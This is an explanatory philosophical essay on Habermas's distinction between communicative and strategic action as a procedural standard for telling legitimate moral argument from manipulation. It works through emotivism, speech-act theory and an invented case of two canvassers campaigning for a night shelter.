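# Communicative and Strategic Action as a Standard for Legitimate Persuasion

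## What question is a procedural standard for persuasion meant to answer?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people believe, want or do through words and other signs, without force or payment. Philosophers disagree about what makes it legitimate. Some use a procedural standard, under which legitimacy depends on how a speaker leads others to a view, not on whether the view is true or good. Similarly, an observer can call a criminal trial fair because the defence saw the evidence and questioned the witnesses, without knowing whether the accused committed the crime.

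Two philosophers drew distinctions that can serve as such a test for argument. One was the German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929 to March 2026). His best-known book is perhaps *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), according to NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*. Habermas distinguished communicative action from strategic action. In communicative action, people coordinate what they do by agreeing on claims that each may challenge and must be ready to support with reasons. In strategic action, one party influences another's decisions in order to succeed, either openly, by threats or bargaining, or covertly.

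The other was Chaïm Perelman, who studied how speakers argue before audiences. He used "persuading" for seeking only the agreement of a particular audience, and "convincing" for claiming the assent of every reasonable being (the "universal audience").

Neither distinction requires anyone to decide first which moral views are correct. That is largely why they are interesting, because an influential theory of moral language seems to leave no other way to tell a good moral argument from effective propaganda.

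### Emotivism and the charge of propaganda

Emotivism is the view that moral statements express and influence attitudes rather than report facts. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson (1908–1979) gave a careful early version of it in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), where he held that people use ethical judgments mainly to influence others. Someone who tells a man that he ought not to steal is trying to get him to disapprove of stealing. If the man grants that nearly everybody disapproves of it but remains unmoved, the speaker will feel that the attempt has failed. Stevenson said that his theory differed from older ones as irrigating a desert differs from describing it.

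Stevenson thought reasons could resolve some moral disagreements. He imagined two friends choosing between the cinema and the symphony. One mentions that Garbo is on at the Bijou, the other that Toscanini is conducting Beethoven, and each hopes the fact will change what the other wants. Moral argument, on his account, works the same way. People often want different things because they believe different things, and evidence can then bring them to agree. But a sympathetic person and a cold one may agree on every consequence of a public dole and still disagree about whether it is good. Stevenson thought no rational method could settle their dispute. The sympathetic one may still describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the other's temperament changes, and Stevenson saw no reason to scorn that, since people's personalities grow through such contact.

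The charge against emotivism starts from two speakers in the same paper. A munition maker declares that war is a good thing, and an unselfish man contends that the supreme good is peace. Stevenson held that both men use the persuasive character of the word "good" in just the same way, and he declined, as an analyst, to judge them. His critics replied that if that is the whole story, "good moral argument" is only a name for the influence one happens to favour, and nothing else separates it from propaganda, meaning organised influence whose makers want it to succeed whether or not its claims would survive challenge. According to the New World Encyclopedia, R. M. Hare wrote *The Language of Morals* (1952) partly to defend rational moral argument against the "propaganda" he saw Stevenson encouraging. Alasdair MacIntyre applied the charge to society. In *After Virtue* (1981), quoted in the Internet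 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre*, he argued that emotivism erases any real difference between manipulative and non-manipulative social relations. He reasoned that people who share no standard for moral argument can only work on one another's feelings, and so treat one another as means.

MacIntyre's version claims too much if it implies that Stevenson could not tell the two kinds of influence apart. Mahon's *MacIntyre and the Emotivists* defends MacIntyre against a critic who called his interpretations of Stevenson travesties, but the critic had some grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that Stevenson divided the ways of changing attitudes through language into "Reason", which uses statements of fact, and "Persuasion", which relies on emotive words, metaphor, rhythm or repetition. He also insisted that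 moral disagreement need not be domineering, since each party may be willing to listen to the other.

Stevenson declined to rank the methods. He counted as a reason any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to alter attitudes, and his colleague Richard Brandt saw a difficulty in this definition. A man might turn against socialised medicine because he has realised that supporting it would cost him his place in his favourite club. On Stevenson's definition, the threat to his membership seems as good a reason as any other. Stevenson answered that to call the consideration irrelevant is to say that it *ought* not to sway the man, which is a further moral judgment. He agreed that most people would make that judgment, but said he was only describing such judgments. The encyclopedia entry *Stevenson, Charles L* similarly describes his general position as the view that the choice between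 methods is always normative.

So an emotivist may condemn the munition maker and fight him. Stevenson urged people to do that, using the words "right" and "wrong" and clear-minded reasons, because no theory of ethics could guarantee that dictators would fail if nobody opposed them. The weakness of this position is that the emotivist's condemnation is one more attempt at influence, and the munition maker can respond with his own. The critics wanted a standard that people on both sides of a moral dispute could apply to their own speakers as well as to their opponents'.

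### Two canvassers and one sentence

An invented case helps show where such a standard might come from. A town is about to vote on whether to open a night shelter. A canvasser rings a resident's bell and says, "On the coldest night of last winter, nineteen people slept outdoors in this town." The statement is true, and after thinking it over, the resident votes for the shelter.

Suppose the canvasser is one of two people. The open canvasser believes in the shelter and chose the sentence because it gives her own reason for supporting it. If the resident asks about the cost, or about the hostel across the river, she will answer as well as she can. If the resident showed her that the shelter would take money from a service that houses more people, she might change her mind and stop canvassing.

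The hired canvasser is paid for each vote. His employer tested several dozen true sentences on sample voters, and he uses this one because it persuaded the most people. If another sentence had scored higher, he would have used that instead, and no objection from the resident could change his goal. He hides both the fee and the testing from the resident.

Both canvassers say the same words in the same friendly tone, in favour of the same measure, and both get the resident's vote. If the open canvasser has reasoned with her and the hired one has merely influenced her, the difference must lie in something other than their words, tone, cause or success.

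### Truth, effect and procedure

Perhaps good moral argument differs from propaganda because it leads people towards what is really right, whereas propaganda succeeds or fails regardless of what is right. This answer suits believers in moral facts, meaning facts about right and wrong that hold independently of anyone's attitudes or agreement. It also draws on a wider worry about emotivism. *The Very Idea Of Ethical Arguments* (2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that moral argument and reflection make sense only if moral judgments can be true or false.

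The answer is no use to someone who doubts that there are moral facts, and it is unsatisfying even to those who believe in them. If the town really ought to open the shelter, both canvassers have led the resident to the truth, but the hired one still hid what he was doing. Believing in moral facts also doesn't stop people from swaying one another by means other than reasons. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore taught that goodness is a real property which people apprehend directly. John Maynard Keynes, one of the circle who took up Moore's ideas, remembered that victory in their disputes went to whoever could speak with the greatest appearance of undoubting conviction. Mahon repeats the details that MacIntyre took from Keynes, including Moore's gasps of incredulity, Lytton Strachey's grim silences and Lowes Dickinson's shrugs.

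Another possible standard is the effect on the hearer. The size of the effect can't be the test, since a strong argument can fail to persuade and a dishonest one can persuade a whole country, and measuring argument by its success would concede the critics' charge. Many people distrust any speech that works by stirring emotion, but a test based on that kind of effect would rule out too much. Among the examples of "Persuasion" in Stevenson's sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the repeated phrases of Martin Luther King's speech at the March on Washington in 1963. A test that groups King with propagandists because his rhythm moved people is flawed. The true sentence about nineteen people outdoors is also moving, whoever says it. Testing whether the speech left the hearer better off requires a view of what is good for her, and on a question like the night shelter, such views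 are part of what the voters disagree about.

That leaves the procedure. We can ask whether each canvasser would answer an objection, whether an objection could change his mind, whether he chose the sentence because it bears on the question or because of its measured effect on people like the resident, and whether he would admit why he chose it. The two canvassers differ on every one of these points, and we can see this without having an opinion about night shelters.

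A procedural standard appeals to someone who doubts that there are moral facts because how a speaker chose her words and what she would do if challenged are ordinary matters of fact, even if they may be hard to discover at a front door. A doubter can investigate them without first deciding whether "the town ought to open the shelter" could be true. People who disagree about the shelter can also use the same test. A resident who detests the shelter can grant that the open canvasser dealt with her fairly, and can find the same fault with a hired canvasser on her own side.

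Habermas's early work shows a political side to the same attraction. He attacked decisionism, his name for the view that political values are subjective and closed to rational persuasion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains his criticism that, on this view, leaders can only choose between competing values or add up people's preferences, and public argument can never bring anyone to a new understanding of what they value. If how people reach a view can be better or worse, public argument can do something that counting preferences cannot. For example, the open canvasser and the resident might both end their conversation with views that neither held before.

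A procedural standard faces an objection close to one Stevenson raised against defining "good" as whatever most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences. He objected that this makes a headcount of informed people the final proof in ethics, and that an aristocrat would simply deny that the headcount had anything to do with goodness. He thought the definition presented "democratic propaganda" as an account of meaning. A sceptic can likewise ask anyone who proposes a procedural standard why the munition maker should care about answering objections if he wins without doing so. Observation is enough to sort speakers by procedure, but condemning the hired canvasser requires a reason for preferring one procedure to another. If that reason turns out to be a moral fact, the move to procedure hasn't helped anyone who doubts such facts.

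### Illocution and perlocution

Habermas looked for such a reason in the nature of speech itself. He borrowed the terms "illocution" and "perlocution" from speech-act theory, the study of speaking as a form of action, which J. L. Austin and John Searle developed. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, a woman on the bank of a pond says to a man lacing his skates, "The ice is thin." She is telling him about the ice and, given the skates, warning him. An illocution is what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as asserting, warning, promising or asking. She may also alarm him, annoy him or send him home *by* saying it, and effects like these are perlocutions.

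A speaker can warn someone without having the aim that warnings usually have. Suppose the ice really is thin, but the woman speaks up because she wants the pond to herself. She has still given him a true warning. Or suppose he is a contrary fourteen-year-old and she hopes the warning will tempt him onto the ice. It is still a warning, although she wants the opposite of its usual effect.

Hare and the philosopher J. O. Urmson thought that emotivists had confused illocution with perlocution. Commending something is an illocution and making the hearer favour it is a perlocution, so a theorist who explains the meaning of "good" by its power to change attitudes seems to mistake the effect of commending for the act itself. According to the Stanford encyclopedia's entry on Stevenson, this objection doesn't apply to him, because he identified a word's meaning with its standing tendency to express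 and evoke attitudes, not with what a speaker is after on a particular occasion. He did change his wording, however. He first wrote that ethical terms tend to "evoke" the hearer's attitude. Allan (2015), in *A Defence of Emotivism*, reports that Stevenson later accepted Urmson's point that "invite" was more accurate, and settled on "invites-so-to-speak". The change matters for the propaganda charge because a speaker can evoke a feeling in people who don't know that anyone is trying to, whereas a hearer recognises an invitation and can turn it down.

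Both canvassers perform the same illocutions, informing the resident of a fact and, in the setting of a campaign, urging her to vote for the shelter. They also share a perlocutionary aim, which is to win her vote. So the hired canvasser's fault cannot be merely that he wants to have an effect, since every campaigner wants that. Habermas held that a speaker can always be open about her illocutionary aims, as when she promises or warns, but not always about her perlocutionary ones. The open canvasser could tell the resident what she wants, why she chose that sentence and what would change her own mind without weakening her case, but the hired canvasser would risk his fee by doing the same.

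## How does Habermas separate communicative from strategic action?

Habermas drew the distinction in "Intermediate Reflections", a chapter of *The Theory of Communicative Action*. *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (Habermas, 1998) reprints the chapter alongside later essays that revise parts of it. Competent speakers can usually tell whether they are trying to reach an understanding with someone or trying to influence them, and they notice when an attempt at understanding has failed, but few could state the standards they use. Habermas tried to state those standards. If he succeeded, someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still accept the distinction, because it comes from an ability they also have.

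Habermas began with the German sociologist Max Weber, who ranked actions by how many things the actor considers. Someone acting with full purposive rationality considers means, ends, values and consequences, while someone acting from habit considers only the means. Habermas objected that this scheme covers only one person pursuing a purpose and leaves out how several people coordinate their plans. He found a better starting point in passages where Weber distinguished an economic order, which can hold because people's interests interlock, from a legal order, which also needs people to recognise its rules as valid. Similarly, two voters can support the same measure because each stands to gain, or because they agree that it is right.

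According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas had drawn a rougher version of this distinction some years earlier, in *Toward a Rational Society* (1970). There he contrasted "work", which included every rational choice of efficient means, with "interaction", in which people coordinate their behaviour through norms they agree on. He used the contrast to attack technocracy, or government by experts and officials, because experts who treat a question about how to live as a technical problem take it out of public debate. Similarly, the hired canvasser's employer has replaced the question the voters have to decide, whether the town should open the night shelter, with the question of which true sentence yields the most votes.

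### Success and understanding

Habermas's 1981 classification sorts actions by whether they deal with things or with other people, and by whether the actor aims at success or at reaching an understanding. An instrumental action deals with things. The actor follows technical rules, and we judge the action by how efficiently it changes a state of affairs. A strategic action also aims at success, but by influencing the decisions of another person who is making choices too. Bettine (2017), in *Um olhar sobre a construção do conceito de ação comunicativa*, explains the difference through exchange, since a person, unlike an object, responds to the actor, and the response may defeat the plan.

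People who act communicatively still have goals of their own. The open canvasser wants the shelter as much as the hired one wants his fee. But in Habermas's account, she pursues her goal only if she and the resident can harmonise their plans based on a shared view of the situation, and she has to do without the resident's vote if they can't.

Habermas insisted that communicative and strategic action are different kinds of action, not two descriptions of the same one. An observer could describe any conversation, including the open canvasser's, as mutual influence, but the participants' attitude determines which kind of action it is. In a 1988 essay he added that a speaker can't intend, in the same speech act, both to reach agreement with a hearer and to exert a causal influence on her. A cook can take credit for an enjoyable meal because he brought it about, but a speaker can't take credit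 for an agreement in that way because the hearer must freely contribute her half. The employer who ranks his sentences by their yield treats the resident's assent much as the cook treats the meal.

The distinction therefore depends heavily on what counts as agreement. Habermas excluded a shared mood, such as a crowd's, because it has no definite content that anyone could accept or reject. He also excluded opinions that merely happen to coincide. Agreement requires each party to accept some content as valid, and to do so for reasons. A bully can get the behaviour that would normally follow from agreement, but neither he nor his victim will think that they have agreed.

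Habermas divided concealed strategic action by whether the actor is aware of the deception. The table gives the whole classification, with an invented example of each kind from the town's campaign.

| Kind of action | How the actor gets a result | A case from the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Works on things by technical rules | A volunteer prints leaflets |
| Openly strategic | Influences a decision through a threat or reward that both parties can see | A landlord tells the resident that he will raise her rent unless she votes for the shelter |
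| Manipulation (concealed) | Influences a decision while knowingly passing this off as an attempt at agreement | The hired canvasser recites his best-scoring sentence as if it were his own reason |
| Systematically distorted communication (concealed) | Does the same, but deceives himself or herself about it | A volunteer thinks she welcomes objections, but she only wants to win and brushes off each one |
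| Communicative | Seeks agreement on claims that the other may challenge | The open canvasser offers the reason that moves her and answers for it |

Habermas used the term "systematically distorted communication" for the unconscious handling of conflicts, which psychoanalysts explain by defence mechanisms. A speaker who does this deceives herself as well as the hearer into thinking that she is acting communicatively. This weakens any test that relies on asking speakers about their motives, because a self-deceived volunteer will say, and believe, that she is ready to change her mind, just as an open canvasser will. One can tell them apart only by how they respond to a good objection.

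### The professor's glass of water

Habermas's simplest case is one person saying something and another answering yes or no. To find out what a speaker vouches for, he looked at the ways a hearer can refuse.

A professor says to a participant in her seminar, "Please bring me a glass of water." He takes this as a request and not as a bare order, and he could refuse it on three grounds. He could dispute its rightness by saying that she has no business treating him like one of her employees. He could dispute her sincerity by saying that she doesn't really want water and only means to show him up in front of the others. Or he could dispute a fact by saying that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the session ends. The professor didn't mention a tap, but her request makes sense only if there is one within reach.

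Habermas held that every speech act aimed at understanding carries claims to truth, rightness and sincerity. He treated comprehensibility as a precondition rather than a fourth claim, since nobody can accept or reject what they don't understand. Usually one claim is most prominent. A speaker mainly claims truth when making a statement or prediction, sincerity when confessing a feeling, and rightness when making a promise or giving an order. The hearer can still challenge the other two claims. For example, a report may be accurate but out of place, because in making it the speaker also enters into a relation with the hearer, and that relation may be improper.

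Habermas distinguished a speaker's claim to truth from his claim to sincerity, which may seem the same because anyone who asserts something presents himself as believing it. His example was a murderer's confession. The murderer may mean every word but get the facts wrong, or he may intend to lie and unknowingly tell the truth. A judge with enough evidence could recognize either case.

The resident can test the canvassers' sentence in the same ways. She can ask who counted the nineteen people and whether some of them had turned down a bed. She can say that a stranger has no right to press her about her vote at her front door. Or she can say, "You don't care about those people; you're only here because someone pays you." The last objection would be unfair to the open canvasser but accurate about the hired one, whose sentence may still be factually correct.

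The hired canvasser can be charged with insincerity even though he believes what he says about the nineteen people. In the seminar example, the participant who suspects the professor accuses her of using a request to achieve something other than what requests are for, without claiming that she said anything false or denying that she would accept the water. Similarly, the canvasser presents the sentence as a reason he stands behind, when he chose it for its score.

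Speakers also redeem each kind of claim differently. If the resident doubts the number, either canvasser can produce the count, and if she doubts that the visit is proper, either can argue that neighbours may discuss a public vote. According to Habermas, however, a speaker cannot redeem a claim to sincerity by giving reasons, and can make it credible only by behaving consistently afterwards. Assurances on the doorstep would not settle the resident's doubt about the hired canvasser's sincerity, but she might settle it herself if she saw him campaigning against the shelter for another client the following week.

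### Why the hearer says yes

A hearer first understands an utterance, then accepts or rejects what the speaker claims, and then acts accordingly. Habermas explained what leads her from understanding to acceptance by comparing two ways of telling someone to stop smoking.

In the simpler case, the speaker just wants the other person to stop smoking. To understand her order, the hearer must know that obeying means putting out the cigarette, and he must know why she expects him to obey. She appeals to no rule, so her expectation must rest on something outside her words, either a penalty she can impose or a reward she can offer. Habermas called this a claim to power. The hearer may have good reason to yield to it, but that reason concerns what will happen to him, not whether he ought to be smoking.

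In the other case a flight attendant tells a passenger to stop smoking because the plane is about to land. The passenger would obey by doing the same thing, but the attendant appeals to safety regulations. If he resists, she will cite the regulations, not the fine. If he doubts the regulations, he has to give reasons, perhaps that they have no legal basis or that nobody could justify them. He can reject her claim only by criticising it, and she must then refute the criticism to defend it. On Habermas's account this exchange of reasons is part of the instruction's meaning, whereas the penalty behind a bare order is external to it.

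The passenger usually complies without asking for any of this. Habermas argued that he does so because the attendant, by raising a claim, implicitly promises that she could support it with convincing reasons if he challenged her. The passenger finds this promise credible, so he accepts the claim, which obliges him to act on it. Habermas called the promise a warranty. It works rather like the warranty on a kettle, which can persuade a customer to buy even if he never uses it.

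Habermas distinguished the validity of a claim, the act of claiming validity, and the redemption of the claim by argument. He held that an utterance can bind the hearer because the speaker offers a warranty to defend the claim, not because the claim is valid. This matters to people who doubt that there are moral facts. When a resident accepts the claim "The town ought to open the shelter," we can say she relied on the speaker's apparent readiness to defend it, without supposing that any fact makes it true.

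The same feature means that an empty warranty can move people as effectively as a sound one. The resident thinks both canvassers would answer for what they say, and she votes on that basis. The hired canvasser's warranty may not be entirely empty, since his employer could brief him so thoroughly on the cost and on the hostel across the river that he would answer questions better than the open canvasser does. The two would then differ only if the resident raised an objection that neither could refute. The open canvasser has undertaken to withdraw or at least weaken her claim in that case, while the hired canvasser would repeat his unchanged next door.

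The resident's possible replies show that the landlord offers no warranty. Habermas described a man who asks a woman to give money to his acquaintance. She can answer that he has no right to ask that of her. If he adds that he will otherwise tell the police about her involvement in some affair, she is more likely to say, "You have nothing you can use against me." Her answer now concerns whether his threat will work, not whether his demand is justified. A cashier facing a bank robber who shouts "Hands up!" is in the same position. When the landlord threatens the resident, her natural reply is that her lease fixes the rent, and neither of them has said anything about whether the town needs a shelter. Offering to lower the rent would be no different, since Habermas counted rewards along with penalties.

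Threats depend on reasons that count only for a particular person in particular circumstances, while a speaker who raises a validity claim relies on reasons that could convince anyone. The man in Brandt's puzzle turned against socialised medicine to keep his place in his club. His fear of losing that place gave him a motive, but it could not support the claim that socialised medicine is wrong, because it would be no reason for someone outside the club. Stevenson could reply that to prefer general reasons is to adopt a norm, like any other moral preference. To answer him, Habermas had to show that the preference is built into speaking itself.

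### Aims that a speaker can't declare

Habermas approached the distinction through perlocutions. He observed that a hearer can understand a request without knowing what else the speaker hopes to get out of it, just as someone can see an acquaintance hurrying down the street without knowing why he is in a hurry.

Habermas took from the philosopher P. F. Strawson the point that speakers often have to keep these further aims to themselves. One can say "I hereby warn you", but not "I hereby mislead you" or "I hereby humiliate you". Habermas gives examples of speakers who would fail if they admitted their aim, including a commander who orders an attack so that his own troops will rush into a trap, someone who proposes a $3,000 bet to embarrass another person, and a host who tells a long story late in the evening to delay a guest's departure.

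A speaker who uses words as a means still needs the hearer to understand and accept them in the ordinary way. The troops must take the order as an order, and the guest must take the story as a story. The speaker therefore has to deceive the hearer by acting as if he had no further aim. Habermas accordingly defined communicative action in 1981 as interaction through language in which all participants pursue only illocutionary aims. He counted an interaction as strategic if even one participant wanted to produce a perlocutionary effect on another.

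Read strictly, this seems to condemn the open canvasser too, because she wants to win a vote. Habermas partly answered this objection in the same chapter. He argued that someone who accepts a warning against leaving her job and therefore stays is acting on an agreement, and the speaker has not produced an effect in her. By the same reasoning, a resident who accepts the canvasser's appeal and then votes for the shelter is also acting on an agreement.

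That answer doesn't cover the many side effects that speakers want and could openly mention, and by 1988 Habermas had changed the scheme. He now called every effect beyond understanding and acceptance "perlocutionary" and sorted these effects by their relation to what the speaker says. In the example of the request for money, the woman hands the money over, as the speaker asked. This pleases the recipient's wife. The speaker's words didn't imply her pleasure, but he could have named it as an aim without putting the request at risk. Now suppose that the man needs the money to prepare a burglary, and that the speaker assumes the woman would never knowingly pay for one. The speaker can bring about this effect only by hiding it, and only an aim of this last kind makes the request concealed strategic action.

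The later scheme treats the canvassers more sensibly. The open canvasser is allowed to want both the vote and her campaign friends' approval, because she could admit to either on the doorstep. The hired canvasser's case depends on the fee and the testing. If the resident would still vote for the shelter after hearing about them, because the nineteen people matter just as much whoever is paying him, then he hid something that made no difference to the result. If she would have shut the door, or rung the hostel before making up her mind, he got her vote by hiding what he was doing. He doesn't know which kind of resident he is talking to. He keeps quiet because he expects that honesty would lose him votes, and that expectation, more than any single resident's reaction, makes his approach manipulative.

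Habermas saw signs of this distinction in everyday behaviour. A speaker who fears that an unwelcome side effect of her words will look deliberate hurries to explain, deny or apologise. If she doesn't, her hearers feel deceived and become calculating too. Concealed strategic action also fails once it is discovered. For example, if a neighbour tells the resident about the hired canvasser's fee, his warmth stops working on her.

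Habermas also allowed for some indirectness among people acting in good faith. At the start of a conversation, the parties may not yet see the situation in the same way, and a speaker may have to hint at what she can't yet say outright. The open canvasser might talk about last winter's weather for a minute before she brings up the shelter. In his view, this isn't strategic action as long as everyone involved treats the whole conversation as an attempt to reach understanding.

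### The argument that strategic speech is parasitic

Habermas conceded that there are countless examples of people using language to get their way. If this use were as basic as speech aimed at understanding, nothing about language itself would justify preferring the open canvasser's procedure to the hired one's. He therefore tried to show that speech aimed at understanding is the original use of language and that the strategic use depends on it.

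A speaker can influence people through words only if the words function as they ordinarily do, so a strategic speaker depends on an existing practice of informing, requesting and warning that he can exploit. A manipulator must also conceal his aim, because the hearer has to believe that the manipulator is taking part in that practice. The open canvasser doesn't depend on manipulators, since her sentence would work just as well in a town where nobody had ever manipulated anyone.

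Habermas supported this with a theory of meaning. Philosophers who explain meaning by truth conditions hold that to understand a statement is to know what would make it true. Habermas broadened this idea to all speech acts, arguing that to understand one is to know what would make it acceptable, which involves knowing what kinds of reasons the speaker could give for it. A resident who had no idea what would count for or against "nineteen people slept outdoors" wouldn't have understood the sentence, so it couldn't have persuaded her. He also concluded that children can learn a language only among people who act communicatively, because they learn it by finding out what those people accept as valid.

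Open threats are a separate case because someone who makes one isn't pretending to do anything else. Habermas argued that an open threat gets its meaning from other settings, in which people use the same sentences to reach an understanding. "I will tell the police" is ordinarily an announcement, and someone who uses it as a threat relies on the hearer's knowledge of what announcements are.

Habermas summed up his position by calling reaching understanding "the inherent telos of human language", where telos is Greek for an end or purpose. If the argument succeeds, we can criticize the hired canvasser without appealing to a moral fact. The canvasser wins the vote by relying on the resident's expectation that he will answer for what he says, though he doesn't intend to. The munition maker who would never consider answering objections does the same whenever he speaks as though he were giving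 reasons. Philosophers have disputed the argument from early on. Tugendhat (1985), in *Habermas on Communicative Action*, asked what Habermas meant by "communicative action" and where such actions belong among actions in general.

### Weak and strong communicative action

In 1981 Habermas classed bare orders, such as "Sit down", with open strategic action. He returned to bare orders and announcements, such as "I will leave tomorrow", in his 1996 essay "Some Further Clarifications of the Concept of Communicative Rationality". Someone who says either of these isn't seeking consensus, but Habermas now thought his earlier classification overlooked that the hearer can still challenge the speaker and that the speaker may be entirely honest.

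Habermas now distinguished actor-relative from actor-independent reasons. An actor-relative reason is good for a particular person because of what that person wants, and others can see that it makes sense for him without sharing the wish. An actor-independent reason is one that all the parties can accept as their own. In one of Habermas's examples, a speaker announces, "I will sign the contract tomorrow in Tokyo". A hearer might reply that the speaker is joking, or that the time difference makes it impossible. These replies dispute the speaker's sincerity and his facts. The hearer can take the announcement seriously without wanting the contract signed, because seeing why the speaker wants to sign it is enough. If the hearer instead replies, "You don't have the legal authority for that", the announcement counts as an act under a norm, and both should be able to accept the same reasons for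 deciding whether the norm permits it.

Habermas called an interaction weakly communicative when the parties claim only truth and sincerity for what they say. They refrain from deceiving each other, but neither expects the other to follow common norms. In strongly communicative action they also claim rightness, and they choose their goals within norms that both accept. Agreement in the strict sense requires them to accept a claim for the same reasons. He applied this requirement to factual statements too. If two people each believe a statement for reasons that are good only for themselves, the claim to truth remains unsettled between them.

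Threats and insults still belonged to neither kind. When someone says "You are behaving like a swine" in order to wound, the sentence has the form of an assertion, but the wish to offend determines its meaning. On this later account, strategic speakers in general let the other side draw conclusions from their statements instead of offering them for it to accept or reject. Habermas's example is the Cuban missile crisis, in which the American side had to fire a shot across the bows to show it was serious, because the two sides mistrusted each other and a verbal announcement no longer carried enough force.

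The revision adds an honest but self-interested speaker to the town's campaign. A shopkeeper tells the resident, "People sleep in my doorway and it drives customers away, so I'm voting for the shelter." The resident can check whether people do sleep there, judge whether he means what he says, and see why he will vote that way. He has acted communicatively in the weak sense, but he hasn't given her a reason to vote with him unless she cares about his trade. The open canvasser's claim that the town ought to shelter these people is more demanding, because her reasons have to hold for the resident as much as for herself.

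The hired canvasser could be as open about his motives as the shopkeeper. If he said, "I get paid for each vote and I'd be glad of yours," the resident would understand him and have no cause to feel manipulated, but she would know no more than before about whether to open the shelter. Honesty about one's motives therefore isn't enough to make persuasion on a moral question a matter of argument. A standard for moral argument has to require the strong kind of communicative action, in which the speaker gives reasons the hearer could adopt as her own.

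Habermas adjusted his theory of meaning to account for bare orders, threats and insults, which he admitted look like counterexamples to the idea that speech aims at agreement. He allowed that a hearer may understand an utterance by knowing what the speaker could achieve with it, including its perlocutionary success. The reasons a hearer must be able to recognise may therefore be actor-relative. Habermas still maintained that people acting strategically towards each other rely on a knowledge of language that they acquired in communicative action.

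Strong communicative action needs shared reasons about what is right, and people often lack them. Habermas thought that norms, unlike the objects we state facts about, don't exist independently of the people who live by them, but that people can still defend a claim about what is right with reasons that are the same for every member of their social world. In settled communities these reasons come from tradition. Elsewhere people have to justify the norms themselves. According to Maeve Cooke, who edited Habermas's volume, people whose common ground gives way can turn to strategic action, stop talking, or move to discourse, in which they examine the disputed claim itself. If the resident denies that a town owes strangers a bed, the open canvasser can offer her something in return for her vote, try the next house, or stay and argue about what towns owe to people who sleep outdoors. That argument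 would follow rules that Habermas still had to justify.

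## Is Habermas's distinction sound as an account of speech?

From 1985 onwards, several critics doubted that Habermas had shown arguing to be more than another way of getting people to do things. If arguing is nothing more, rules for it are hardly worth justifying. The critics' objections are easier to judge if we separate two readings of his distinction between communicative and strategic action. On the motive reading, speech is communicative if the speaker seeks understanding and strategic if the speaker seeks success. On the coordination reading, an interaction is communicative when the parties' plans fit together because the hearer accepts a claim for reasons. It is strategic when the plans fit together because of something else, such as a penalty, a reward or a deception.

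The two readings usually lead to the same judgement, but not always. Suppose the open canvasser calls on a lonely resident who takes in nothing about the nineteen people, enjoys the company and votes for the shelter to please her. The canvasser's motive was communicative, yet reasons played no part in the vote. Now suppose the hired canvasser calls on a resident who would have voted the same way if she had known about his fee. He set out to manipulate her, but the fact about the nineteen people persuaded her. We judge the speaker on the motive reading and the agreement on the coordination reading.

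### Intention or structure

In a 1985 comment, Erling Skjei accused Habermas of contradicting himself by relying on the speaker's intention in a theory that was supposed to be about the structure of language. Roman (2016) defends the charge in *Habermas, lecteur de J. L. Austin*. Habermas wanted to show that the preference for understanding lies in language itself. But in 1981 he classed a speaker as strategic if she wanted to produce a perlocutionary effect, and that depends on what she decides to do with her words. If the difference between communicative and strategic speech comes down to her decision, it is a matter of her personal ethics, and the preference for understanding does not lie in language.

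Roman illustrates this with a man who promises to help a woman with repairs in her home while secretly hoping to seduce her. He makes a real promise and keeps it, so only his intention could make the promise strategic.

Skjei proposed keeping Habermas's analysis of speech acts and their validity claims while dropping the distinction between communicative and strategic action. According to Roman, Habermas replied that manipulation works only because the hearer expects sincerity, and that a person's choice about whether to enter into argument doesn't change what communication is for. Roman thinks Skjei's proposal would remove the core of the theory. In his view, the theory is really about intentions and would be better stated that way, though he rejects that version too.

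In a 1986 essay, Habermas wrote that communicative and strategic action differ primarily in their structure, not in the actors' attitudes, and admitted that his earlier way of introducing them may have caused misunderstanding. By 1988 he was distinguishing them by how the parties coordinate. In strategic action, they coordinate by influencing each other, and language only transmits information. In communicative action, they coordinate through the commitments they take on by accepting each other's claims. He kept a role for attitudes, because he thought that anyone who uses speech to reach an understanding has to stop treating the hearer as an object to be influenced.

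The coordination reading handles Roman's example better. The promise coordinated the two people's plans, since she bought the paint and he turned up on the day. But she didn't agree to an evening with a suitor, and if she would have refused his help had she known, he got his way on that point by concealment. So one part of the arrangement rested on her acceptance of a claim and another on her ignorance, whereas on the motive reading we have to judge the visit as a whole.

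### Threats and bare commands

Skjei, Tugendhat and Rolf Zimmermann all criticized Habermas's account of commands. In 1981 he treated orders backed only by a threat as a separate class of speech act, which doesn't fit his view that hearers understand speech acts through their validity claims. A cashier understands "Hands up!" even though the robber claims no right to give the order.

In an example from Tugendhat, a foreigner who has just arrived in town hears a child say, "Give me some money." He seems to understand the request as soon as he knows what handing over the money would involve, and he needs no view about whether the child is entitled to ask.

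Habermas answered that the foreigner must also know what could entitle the child to ask, for example that children may beg from foreigners in the streets of Lima. Like the participant in the professor's seminar, the foreigner could dispute a fact or the speaker's sincerity, but he would reject the request itself only by saying that people shouldn't be begging any more. Habermas added that the entitlement could rest on no more than a general duty to help people in distress.

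Habermas revised his view of the bank robber's threat. He said he had been wrong to make a separate class out of an extreme case, and that as a sociologist he should have known better. Power that people merely submit to shades into power they recognise as authority, so a threat and a legitimate order differ in degree. He still regarded the pure threat as parasitic on legitimate orders.

An example that Roman develops from Austin fits this sliding scale. A ship's captain tells a sailor to gather wood, and the sailor must obey. After a shipwreck, the captain says the same words on a desert island, and the sailor is free to refuse. Roman uses the case to argue that Habermas ignores social rank, without which many speech acts can't be performed. But it also suggests why the boundary between communicative and strategic action is blurred. In the first days on the island, the sailor might obey partly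 out of respect for the captain's judgement and partly for fear of a court martial if a ship should come.

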